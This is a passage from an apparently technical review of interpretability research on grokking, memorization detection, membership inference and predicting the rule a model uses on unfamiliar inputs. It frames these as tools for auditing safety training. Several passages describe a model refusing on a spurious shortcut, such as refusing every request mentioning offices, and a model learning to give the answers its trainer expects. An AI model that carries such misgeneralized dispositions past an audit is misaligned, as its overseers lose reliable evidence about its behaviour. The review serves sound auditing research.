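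Neither result provides a warning that works without test data. Computing the alignment gap requires labeled test examples, and anyone who has those can measure test accuracy directly. The critical dimension needs only training examples, but it can also fall in a network that is memorizing. In Stephenson and colleagues' image classifiers, the last layers learned to separate mislabeled pictures by their wrong training labels. This separation raises manifold capacity, which is the number of classes divided by the critical dimension, so the critical dimension falls. The geometric measures also depend on the architecture. As the networks learned, the centers of different classes became more aligned in fully connected networks and less aligned in transformers.

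The measures were more useful for diagnosing a suspicious case of apparent grokking. Researchers can produce a grokking-like delay on handwritten digits by making the initial weights several times larger than usual and training on only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. Chou and colleagues found that the probe's accuracy fell and the critical dimension rose before test accuracy improved, so the representation was getting worse. With ordinary weights and the full dataset, the delay and these signs disappeared. They regard this example as an artifact of the training recipe.

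### Early warning when the rule is known

Nanda and colleagues could use restricted and excluded loss to reveal hidden progress in modular addition because they knew the rule. In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) found a task where knowing the rule hardly helped. Their networks had to classify whether two numbers from 0 to 47 were either both even or both odd. The correct answers form a checkerboard on a grid of all possible pairs, so the researchers could separate the part of a network's output that followed the checkerboard from the rest.

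In four runs, the restricted loss stayed near chance level for thousands of epochs and began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss did. Measures that track the growth of weights and features did no better. The weights' distance from their starting values leveled off early in training, and the checkerboard's share of activity in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until about the time the network generalized.

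Lin and Wang got a much earlier signal by temporarily changing the weight decay during training. Starting from a saved checkpoint, they raised or lowered it for 500 epochs, restored the original value, and recorded when the network reached 90% test accuracy. Early in the delay before generalization, the size of the change had no consistent effect on when the network reached 90%. From roughly 4,000 epochs before the unchanged run reached 90%, larger increases made the network generalize sooner, and larger decreases made it generalize later. The same ordering appeared before generalization in sparse parity and modular addition.

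However, this signal is not a forecast, because the researchers could see it only by continuing to train every disturbed copy until it generalized, and they needed test examples to know when that happened. They also chose runs with a long delay and a sharp rise, which only 105 of 1,000 runs on the even-odd task had. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether the ordering would be absent in a network that never generalizes.

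### When to read a measure

Effective rank changes too late to signal generalization. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 59 and measured the effective rank of the embedding, the table of weights that turns each input number into a vector. When test accuracy reached 90%, effective rank was 3 to 5 times its final value in fully connected networks and 1.3 to 1.5 times in transformers. The fully connected networks typically finished compressing their embeddings 17,000 to 18,000 steps after they had generalized, about as long as they had taken to generalize.

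Measuring effective rank only at the moment of grokking would also have missed the largest difference between Truong's networks. Two groups trained with slightly different limits on the size of the weights had effective ranks of about 46 and 48 at that moment. The first group's rank then stayed near 42, even though its test accuracy leveled off at about 99%, while the second group's fell to about 12. A network can therefore answer almost all new sums correctly without a low-rank embedding.

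Waiting longer only partly solves the problem. Some networks stayed at a rank of about 22 after generalizing and dropped to about 4 much later, so a researcher could mistake the first plateau for the final value. The timing of compression also depends on the architecture. When Truong changed a transformer only by adding layer normalization (which rescales the activations within a layer), the share of compression completed by the time of grokking fell from 87% to 25%. The experiment used few runs, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

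Other measures change before test accuracy does. Truong cites work by Sivasankar in which a measure of synchronization between the frequencies in a network's circuit reached its final level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. But that measure is defined in terms of waves, so it is useful only to someone who already expects a wave-like rule.

### Late collapse

A network can also lose a rule after learning it. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) continued training far longer than usual, up to 10 million steps on handwritten digits. Test accuracy rose and later fell, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. Unlike ungrokking, this collapse happened without any change to the training data. Prakash and Martin describe it as a return to chance, but they measured test accuracies of roughly 50–70%, well above chance, which is 10% on digits and less than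 1% on addition modulo 113.

Prakash and Martin looked for the collapse in the weights alone. Their main measure first shuffles the entries of a layer's weight matrix W at random, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement. Random-matrix theory then predicts a range for the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which describe how strongly the shuffled matrix acts in different directions. For a large N × N matrix whose entries have variance σ², the upper limit is 4σ². Prakash and Martin call an eigenvalue far above this limit a correlation trap. Because shuffling preserves the individual weights, a trap can indicate that some of them are abnormally large. In a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs, one weight of about 28σ is enough to exceed the limit.

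Their second measure is the exponent α, estimated from the unshuffled matrix by assuming that the number of large eigenvalues λ falls off in proportion to λ^−α. The theory behind it predicts the best generalization when α is near 2. The table gives averages for each phase. The digit results come from a run with initial weights four times the usual size.

| Task and phase | Test accuracy | Exponent α | Traps per layer |
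|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, before generalization | 49% | 6.4 | 0 |
| Digits, generalizing | 89% | 2.7 | 0 |
| Digits, after collapse | 62% | 1.4 | 4.6 |
| Addition, before generalization | 40% | 4.1 | 0 |
| Addition, generalizing | 97% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Addition, after collapse | 68% | 3.9 | 4.9 |

The exponent moved in opposite directions in the two collapses. In the addition network it returned almost to its early value, so the exponent alone could not distinguish a network that had lost the rule from one that had not yet learned it. The traps could distinguish them, but they do not reliably indicate a collapse. When Prakash and Martin trained the digit network with weight decay, it also developed traps, two in the first layer and one in the second, although its test accuracy barely fell. The earlier version of their study, *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), lists one trap per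 layer at peak test accuracy, while the 2026 version lists none, so the count may depend on the choice of threshold.

Several other measures did not clearly indicate the collapse, including the overall size of the weights, the share of inactive units, and how much the outputs changed when 10% of the weights were deleted. The share of inactive units was about the same at peak accuracy as after the collapse.

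Checking for the known rule would have given mixed results. In one addition network, the average output followed the same frequencies before and after the collapse. But the share of the embedding's variation at those frequencies rose from 28% before generalization to 89% at peak accuracy, then fell to 12% after the collapse.

The addition experiments are stronger evidence for late collapse, because the digit experiments used the large initial weights and small dataset that Chou and colleagues consider an artifact. Prakash and Martin also found many layers with exponents below 2 in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that these layers might harm performance unpredictably, but did not link the layers to any particular failure.

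### Expert routing in a language model

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for such measures in a working language model in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, published at ICLR 2026. They examined ten checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMoE, an open 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of OLMoE contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The sequence of experts that handles a text is its pathway through the model.

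Li and colleagues counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it had fallen below a threshold and stayed close to its final value. They then measured how the pathways of memorized texts continued to change:

- Pathway distance compares two texts. For each layer, the researchers list the most heavily used experts until these account for 70% of the routing weight. The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text's list into the other's.
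- Pathway consistency concerns a single text. Each expert has a vector in the router's weights, and the researchers average these vectors according to how much the text uses each expert. They then compute the cosine similarity between the averages in neighboring layers.

After the loss settled, related texts followed increasingly similar pathways, and each text's pathway became more consistent from layer to layer. When a math text was paired with a code text, the distance between their pathways showed no steady change, which suggests that the trend did not simply reflect a general change in routing.

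The researchers lightly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then compared both measures with benchmark scores in mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry. Across checkpoints, benchmark accuracy correlated with pathway distance at −0.93 to −0.98 and with consistency at 0.92 to 0.99. (The published formula for consistency gives higher values to less consistent pathways, but in the reported correlations, higher values mean more consistent pathways.) Training loss was a poor guide, with correlations of −0.07 to 0.79.

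These correlations are less impressive than they look. Each uses only a few checkpoints, because the researchers left out those from before accuracy began its sustained rise. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly over such a period, so the number of training steps might have predicted accuracy about as well. Without the earlier checkpoints, the correlations also can't show whether the measures detect the start of the rise. A low pathway distance is also ambiguous, because nearly all texts took the same route very early in training, before the model had learned much.

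"Grokking" is a questionable name for what Li and colleagues observed. In the original grokking experiments, a network saw the same examples many times and failed on new examples of the same task. OLMoE saw most of its training text about once, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that its loss on some texts may have settled at a low level before the model trained on them, which would be generalization rather than memorization. OLMoE was also trained on one task, predicting web text, and tested on another, answering benchmark questions.

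Grouping the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them consistently correctly also makes the improvement look more sudden, because accuracy within each group had to jump at about that checkpoint. The results support the more modest claim that performance on some benchmarks kept improving after the loss on related training texts had leveled off, and that routing changed over the same period.

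### From training curves to an audit

A useful internal measure should also beat simpler measures that use only outputs. *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* describes one such measure for models fine-tuned on math problems, the model's accuracy on the training problems before it starts to reproduce their exact reasoning steps. This accuracy characterizes test performance well without access to activations. Li and colleagues compared their routing measures only with training and validation losses.

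Most of the internal measures can be interpreted only by comparing checkpoints from the same training run. An effective rank of 46 or an exponent of 4 means little by itself, and an auditor may have only the finished model. Thresholds from another model are a poor substitute, since layer normalization alone can change when during training a measure changes.

None of these studies tested its measures on a behavior such as refusal, where several rules fit the training data. A model that learned a shortcut, such as refusing every request about offices, could show well-separated classes or similar pathways as easily as one that learned the intended rule.

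## Detecting memorization in language and diffusion models

Copying is the easiest kind of memorization to verify because researchers can compare a model's output with its training data. A language model may continue a passage exactly as the training data did, or an image generator may reproduce a training photo. Researchers have used such copies to calibrate detectors on working models as well as on small networks trained for the purpose.

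High probability alone does not show that a model memorized a sentence, because the sentence may be a stock phrase. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) therefore divides the probability of a passage s after its original opening p by its average probability after other openings, P(s | p)/P(s). *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) reports that whether text planted in the training data counts as memorized can depend on which measure the researcher uses.

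### Stored images and spiky activations

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. During training, it learns to recover images from noisy copies. The best solution for a finite training set would turn each noisy input into a weighted average of the nearest training images, so the model could only reproduce them. Real networks can generate new images because they do not reach that solution.

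*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂[W₁ᵀx]₊, where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. If the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and every pair of images has a negative dot product, the training loss has a local minimum (a solution that no small change improves) in which each image is stored in the weights of a single unit. A noisy copy of one image has a large positive dot product with the stored original and negative dot products with the other stored images, so it activates only one unit.

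When there are far more images than units and the images form clusters, the loss has another local minimum. In this solution, the units encode the main directions of variation within each cluster, and an image activates several of them moderately. A network can also combine the two solutions by giving duplicated images their own units and generalizing on the rest.

These theorems show that such solutions exist, and small trained networks found them. A network trained on five photos of faces stored the photos, while one trained on 10,000 learned common features. But unfamiliar images also produced spiky activations in the memorizing network, so spikiness there revealed how the network stored its data but not whether a particular image was in the training set.

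The detector measures spikiness as the standard deviation of the activations. For 100 units, this is about 1.0 if one unit has an activation of 10 and the rest are at zero, but 0.3 if ten units have an activation of 1 each and the rest are at zero. To test an image, Zhang and colleagues add a little noise to it, pass the noisy image through the model without a prompt, take each channel's highest activation in one middle layer, and compute the standard deviation across channels. They compared the detector with an earlier method that also needs no prompt.

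| Training data and model | AUC | Memorized images caught at 1% false alarms | Caught by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.987 | 96.1% | 91.5% |
| ImageNet, DiT | 0.995 | 91.2% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR-10, EDM | 0.998 | 98.4% | 1.3% |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen memorized image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-memorized one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Stable Diffusion, a method that compares the model's outputs with and without the prompt did equally well, so the internal measure's main advantage there was that it needed no prompt.

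The test cases were unusually clear. For ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the researchers counted an image as memorized if its copy-detection score against the nearest training image was above 0.9 and as generalized if the score was below 0.5, and they left out the images in between. For LAION, they used prompts that earlier work had selected to produce either memorized or generalized images. The detector's results therefore don't show how it handles an image that copies a face but changes the background.

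Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, used the same statistic to flag memorization before an image is finished. They trained a scoring model on labeled examples, recorded the highest score that each of 383 non-memorized images reached during generation, and set the threshold so that a new image of that kind would exceed it at most 5% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the system caught 99.6% of memorized images with a 5.0% false alarm rate. The 5% guarantee covers only new images that resemble those 383, and this study also left out the intermediate cases.

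Copied images have other internal signs besides spikiness. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traces memorized images in Stable Diffusion to a few attention heads in early layers, which behave very differently with and without the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also tried to change the style of images by adding a vector to the representation. As the vector grew, non-memorized images changed smoothly, while memorized ones barely changed at first and then changed abruptly. This result supports the theory, although the evidence consists of example images.

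### When a stored answer competes with a computed one

Researchers can give language models tasks in which a memorized answer differs from a computed one. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained models to add four numbers, except when the last two formed one of ten special pairs, such as 91 and 497. For those, the target was a meaningless code. They tested the models on new sums that contained a special pair, counting the code as memorization and the correct sum as generalization. They stopped training GPT-2 when it gave the code 62% of the time and the correct sum 38%.

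To find how the two behaviors differ internally, the researchers swapped the first two numbers. This changes neither the sum nor the special pair, but it sometimes switched the model from one answer to the other. They collected activations from such pairs of inputs and trained a classifier on each layer to tell the two behaviors apart. The classifiers were more accurate in later layers.

Then they shifted the activations of the neurons most correlated with the behavior to see whether the model would switch. They repeated this on a second task, in which the model had to infer a person's color from a short text or repeat a color associated with that person in training. The table shows how often the switch succeeded in Llama 3.2.

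| Task | Switch | Neurons found in the same task | Neurons found in the other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | memorized to computed | 92.3% | 15.4% |
| Addition | computed to memorized | 66.7% | 9.3% |
| Colors | memorized to computed | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Colors | computed to memorized | 50.9% | 22.8% |

This is good causal evidence within a task. Huang and colleagues also describe the neurons as reusable across tasks, but three of the four transfer results are poor. Their comparison with random neurons adds little support, because shifting random neurons never produced either answer and so had just broken the model's output. The results suggest that each task has its own internal switch, and a detector built on one task may be useless on another.

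Whether the code counts as memorization is also debatable. The model gave the code for sums it had never seen, and every training example with a special pair supported that answer. One could equally say the model had learned two rules and its activations showed which one it was about to follow. Distinguishing between two rules is closer to the auditor's problem than detecting copying is, but the researchers knew both rules in advance and could construct inputs for which the rules gave different answers.

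*Reason to Rote* trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers after replacing 5% of the training answers with wrong ones that no rule could produce, with every digit changed. At first, the models gave the correct sums even for the examples with wrong answers. They memorized the wrong answers only later.

After memorizing the corrupted examples, the model still partly computed the correct sums, but its last layer replaced them with the memorized answers. The researchers applied the model's final readout to earlier layers and checked the first digit of the answer. In the third of four layers, the readout gave the correct digit for about 50% of the corrupted examples and the memorized digit for about 10%. In the last layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%. This resembles the latent generalization found in image classifiers, but here the correct answer appears before the memorized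 one.

A second task showed that the memorized answers depended on the computation they replaced. To compute the answer to "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model must first identify Adam's mentor. When the researchers removed the mentor's identity from the representation, this disrupted the memorized wrong answers too, though less than the computed ones, even though a memorized answer can be recalled without identifying the mentor. The two kinds of answer also relied on largely the same circuit, whereas mostly separate neurons supported them in Doshi and colleagues' modular-addition network.

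The addition models stored their exceptions as small changes to existing neurons. One neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7000 and 9000. For 3536 + 4028, which the model had memorized as 6108 instead of 7564, the neuron's activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18. When the researchers replaced the later layers' neuron activations with those from before memorization, the model largely stopped giving memorized answers and still answered new sums correctly.

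These were small models trained from scratch, and, as with the image classifiers, the method works only because the memorized answers are wrong.

### Weights that many examples share

A model can recite a passage without contradicting any rule, so researchers also need a method that doesn't depend on wrong answers. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for weights that the model uses for only a few examples. Curvature describes how sharply the loss bends upward when the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the curvature is very high in some directions, because a small change to the weights in those directions stops the model from reciting the passage.

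Averaging over many texts reverses which directions are sharper. If one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single text and zero for 999 others, its average curvature is 0.1. Another direction, which all 1,000 texts use, has a curvature of 2 for each, so its average is 2. The direction that stores one passage is therefore 50 times sharper for that passage but 20 times flatter on average. This happens because different memorized passages use different directions, so their curvature does not add up as it does in a direction that many texts share.

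Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens (word pieces) of text to approximate the average curvature of the loss with respect to each weight matrix W. They computed A, the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of activations entering W, and G, the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at W's output. If v is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, and u is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, then the direction uvᵀ in weight space has a curvature of about λμ. In three late layers of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, they kept the highest-curvature directions accounting for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

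The unedited model could complete nearly all the test passages word for word, producing the next 48 tokens after a 64-token opening. After the edit, it completed 3.4% of them. On a separate set of historical quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier method that learns from labeled examples of memorized text left 60.0% of the quotations intact. The edit did make the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. It affected other abilities very unevenly:

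| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning without numbers | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one example, the edited model reasoned through a word problem exactly as before, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edit also reduced accuracy more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on who runs which company fell by 78%, while accuracy on the most frequent kinds of fact barely changed.

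The losses in arithmetic show that low curvature indicates narrow use, which is different from memorization. Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model had memorized arithmetic problems or was using precise computations that few other texts need. Refusal would be ambiguous in the same way, because few ordinary texts call for it. The weights responsible could have low average curvature whether they implement a sound rule or a memorized list of requests.

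Curvature describes how the loss responds when the weights change. It characterizes the model over a whole sample of text and does not show whether a single output was memorized. The researchers connected this weight-based measure to activations by measuring how strongly inputs engage each group of directions. In one late layer, memorized text engaged the flattest half of the directions 23.1% more strongly than other text did.

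There is also a simple alternative to the curvature explanation. Deleting the directions with the smallest singular values from certain weight matrices, which requires no text, reduced recitation almost as much in the 7-billion-parameter model, to 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The curvature-based edit did better in an image classifier trained with 10% random labels. It cut the share of memorized labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, and the classifier then gave the true class for 66.5% of those images, compared with 58.9% after the simpler edit. Merullo and colleagues caution that deleted text may resurface after further training.

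### Was this example in the training data?

Other methods try to detect membership, meaning whether an example was in the training data. Membership is a weaker condition than memorization, since a model can learn from a text without storing it.

*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's representations with and without a passage in its prompt. Across nine models, a classifier separated passages that were probably in the training data from later ones with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.95, while methods based on the passage's probability scored at most 0.60. But the passages also differed in age, because one group came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the other from after February 2018. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) found that simple classifiers using only the text could often separate such groups better than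 existing methods.

On a different test set, Yu and colleagues' method scored between 0.48 and 0.55, no better than chance. They attribute this to a difference in origin between the set's members and non-members, which is puzzling because such a difference should normally make two groups easier to separate. The method could also have failed because it had been detecting the age of the Wikipedia passages. The researchers matched passages by topic, but that would not rule this out.

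In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared their probes with a classifier that saw only the text. For one model's original training data, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.78, well above that baseline. For data from the later stage in which another model was trained to follow instructions, the best AUCs on two datasets were only 0.553 and 0.605. Refusal training usually happens in this later stage.

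They then tested whether further training changes the representation or its readout. At each layer, they measured how well a new linear probe and the model's own readout could each predict a text's next token from the same activations. To isolate the effect of membership, they subtracted the change for texts outside the training set from the change for texts inside it. Fine-tuning models to reproduce texts improved both measures more for the training texts than for other texts. A form of reinforcement learning (training by reward) designed to expose membership mainly affected the readout.

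After a more ordinary kind of reinforcement learning, solution probabilities and internal measures showed almost no sign of which problems a model had trained on. Dai and colleagues trained a model on 640 math problems, rewarding correct final answers and adding a small bonus for format. They tracked 64 of these problems and 64 similar held-out ones. Accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the held-out ones. But the probability the model assigned to the written solutions separated the two groups no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.494, compared with 0.908 after two rounds of fine-tuning on those solutions. The internal measures hardly distinguished the groups either. Both kinds of measure concern the text of the written solutions, which the reward never used.

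The gap in accuracy was modest and statistically uncertain, but it is a reason for auditors to be cautious, because training can change behavior on particular examples without leaving the same traces as copying. Developers often use reinforcement learning for safety training too.

Gwak, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *LaRA*, had some success with a detector designed for this kind of training. It blanks out key information in math problems and measures how far the representations move, in what direction, and how stable they are when the blanked problem is reworded. Its AUC was 0.80 on one model, but each model's test used only 30 training problems and 30 problems from a 2026 competition. The two groups again came from different sources. Comparing each problem with similar ones removes some of the resulting bias, but probably not all of it.

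### Recalling text and having a disposition

Verbatim recall leaves detectable traces. In diffusion models, these traces are strong enough to identify clear copies with few false alarms. In language models, researchers can remove most recitation while leaving much of the model's reasoning intact. The evidence is considerably weaker for detecting whether a particular example was in the training data (membership), especially after the later stages of training.

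Refusal is a tendency to respond in a certain way to a whole range of requests. An auditor can learn little about that tendency from the fact that a model has stored the wording of its refusals, because a model with an excellent rule for recognizing harm might still output the same sentence, "I can't help with that", every time it refuses. The auditor needs to know what determines when the model refuses.

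The detectors' success also depends on features that refusals lack. A copied photo closely matches one training image, a long recited passage is too specific to arise by chance, and a wrong sum contradicts the rule for addition. A refusal of a harmful request is short, matches thousands of training answers and doesn't contradict any rule.

Most importantly, these detectors test whether a model has stored something about a particular example, but a disposition also applies to requests that were never in the training data. If a model refuses a new request only because the request mentions an office, even a perfect detector would correctly find no stored example. An auditor could mistake that result for evidence that the safety training generalized.

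## Predicting the rule a model will use on unfamiliar inputs

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the general problem behind the office shortcut in refusal training. If the same behavior is best for two goals throughout the training data, the model may pursue either goal on new inputs. Correct labels don't remove this ambiguity, because the model may learn to give correct answers or to give the answers its trainer would give, and both fit every example.

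In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) built a small version of this problem where they could examine networks' internals on familiar inputs, predict the networks' behavior on unfamiliar ones, and check the prediction.

### Counting or nesting

Their networks read a string of parentheses and answered true or false. Two rules fitted the training data:

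- **Counting:** the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Nesting:** the counts are equal, and at no point from the left have there been more closing than opening parentheses.

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "(()". They disagree about "())(". The counting rule accepts it because it has two opening and two closing parentheses, but the nesting rule rejects it because the third character closes a parenthesis that was never opened. The training data contained only strings on which the rules agree. The unfamiliar test set contained 1,000 strings on which they disagree, so a network that followed the counting rule would accept all of them and one that followed the nesting rule would reject them all.

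Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with different numbers of layers and attention heads, amounts of weight decay, starting weights and data orders. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 networks always followed the counting rule, and 28 gave the nesting answer at least 90% of the time. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights or the data order changed how often a network gave the nesting answer by more than 90 percentage points. Only 53% of the networks gave one rule's answer at least 80% of the time, although Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing.

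They also studied 79 language models that turned English statements into questions. Moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary turns "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" into "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", moving the first auxiliary gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models had perfect accuracy on familiar sentences.

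### A marker in the attention patterns

An attention head collects information from other positions in a text, giving each position a weight. Li and colleagues examined these weights at the end of each string, where the network gives its answer. A position is a violation if closing parentheses outnumber opening ones up to and including that point. In "()))", which both rules reject, the third and fourth positions are violations. In some heads, the weights separated violations from all other positions. The researchers called a head hierarchical if its weights did this in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions.

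One-layer networks had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 deeper networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head gave mostly nesting answers on the unfamiliar strings. However, about a third of the networks that gave mostly nesting answers had no hierarchical head. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) offers a likely reason by showing that a transformer can handle nested parentheses with nearly uniform attention. A head that attends equally to every token so far can compute the share of closing parentheses, and a later layer can check whether that share ever exceeded one half.

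Li and colleagues then tested three ways of predicting which networks had learned nesting. The table gives the AUC of each (0.5 is chance).

| Predictor | New networks, familiar training settings | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Examining a model's internals helped predict which rule it would use mainly when the predictor had not seen that combination of layer count and weight decay before. For familiar combinations, those two settings alone predicted the rule better.

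The marker in the language models was a head that put more than a fifth of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in most familiar sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly moved the correct auxiliary in unfamiliar sentences. That is only modestly better than the rate for all 79 models, which the reported figures imply was about two thirds. The attention pattern is also as ambiguous as the behavior, because the main auxiliary always comes first in the familiar sentences, so a head that attends to it could be tracking either grammar or word order. Only a comparison across many models could show which rule the pattern goes with.

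### When disabling the marker strengthens the behavior

To find out whether the parentheses networks relied on these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. The effect depended on which of two types of hierarchical head a network had:

- A violation-detecting head always gives more weight to violations.
- A sign-matching head gives more weight to violations if the string ends on one, and to the other positions if it does not.

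Networks with violation-detecting heads gave fewer nesting answers after the ablation, as expected if the heads helped carry out the rule. Networks with sign-matching heads gave more nesting answers, so those heads had been suppressing the nesting rule even though they predicted its presence. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

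Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a side effect of learning the nesting rule or mechanisms that malfunction on unfamiliar strings. They doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because weight decay tends to remove such leftovers but made these heads more common.

These results come from classifying each head by its behavior on the unfamiliar strings, which an auditor could not observe in advance. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favoring violations on unfamiliar ones. When the researchers classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to weaken nesting. An auditor with only familiar data would therefore have missed the reversal.

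Ablation tests on familiar strings would not have helped much either. Making attention uniform lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). The networks may contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the ablation on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

In the language models, ablating the marker heads changed behavior on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Li and colleagues therefore present the reversal as proof that a predictive pattern can oppose the behavior it predicts, but they do not claim that this is common.

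### A rule that governed only unfamiliar inputs

Eighteen of the one-layer networks followed neither rule on the unfamiliar strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening parenthesis and rejected it otherwise. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, where it would accept about half of the strings that should be rejected and so be only about 75% accurate.

Li and colleagues suspect the cause is a circuit that the networks learned early and later suppressed only on familiar inputs. All 18 networks were trained without weight decay, while every one-layer network trained with it followed the counting rule. Many of the networks that ended up following the counting rule also seemed to judge by the first symbol earlier in training.

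A rule the auditor hasn't thought of is a worse problem than choosing between two known rules. The first-symbol rule had no detectable effect on familiar inputs, and the researchers discovered it by comparing many networks' answers to unfamiliar strings. An auditor who asked only whether these networks count or nest would have been wrong either way.

### Predicting errors from causal features

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, reached a more favorable conclusion about causal analysis. They tried to predict which answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model would be correct after the inputs changed. One task asked whether an item's price lay between two limits. Earlier research had found that a model solves this by checking each limit separately and combining the results.

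To locate such an intermediate result, the researchers searched for a set of directions in the model's activations that they could transplant between inputs. If P projects onto those directions, they replaced the activations h₁ for one input with

(I − P)h₁ + Ph₂,

where h₂ comes from another input. This keeps everything about the first input except the intermediate result, which now comes from the second. The search looks for directions whose transplant changes the answer as the known procedure predicts.

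Huang and colleagues used these directions in two ways. The first, **counterfactual simulation**, tests whether the model computed the intermediate result properly on a new input. Suppose the new question gives prices in lira instead of dollars, and the item costs less than the upper limit. The researchers transplant the intermediate result from this question into familiar questions that the model answered correctly, including some where the item was too expensive. The answers to the questions with too-expensive items should change from "no" to "yes". If the transplants usually have the expected effect, the method predicts that the model's answer to the lira question is correct.

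**Value probing** takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the intermediate result, such as "below the limit" or "above the limit", from the same directions. If the classifier has low confidence on a new input, the method predicts that the model will make an error.

The researchers compared both methods with the model's confidence in its answer and with an ordinary probe trained to recognize correct answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows AUC for five of the ten shifts they tested. Each row uses the best version of the confidence score for that shift.

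| Task and change | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price limits, new currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Naming a recipient, names in another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Unlearning instruction, longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
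| Unlearning instruction, reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The ordinary probe scored 0.955 on familiar price questions, but a change of currency removed most of its advantage over guessing. Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten shifts and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Part of the improvement came from choosing better features. Training the same kind of probe on the causal directions raised its score for names in another language from 0.607 to 0.806, but made no difference in the multiple-choice task.

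Some early-layer representations had a strong causal effect on the model's answer but were poor predictors of whether that answer was correct, probably because the model computed them equally well in both cases.

The method also requires some knowledge of how the model solves the task. It worked best on tasks with a known procedure. The last two rows come from the task closest to refusal among the five, which is based on research into guardrails that make a model behave as if it had forgotten something. On that task, counterfactual simulation did worse than confidence on longer prompts, and its small lead on reworded prompts was within measurement uncertainty.

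### Two kinds of prediction

Huang and colleagues conclude that only features a model uses to make its predictions can reliably signal its behavior. As a universal claim, this conflicts with the sign-matching heads in Li and colleagues' study, which predicted nesting even though they worked against it. But Li and colleagues predicted which networks in a large group had learned a rule, while Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers were correct.

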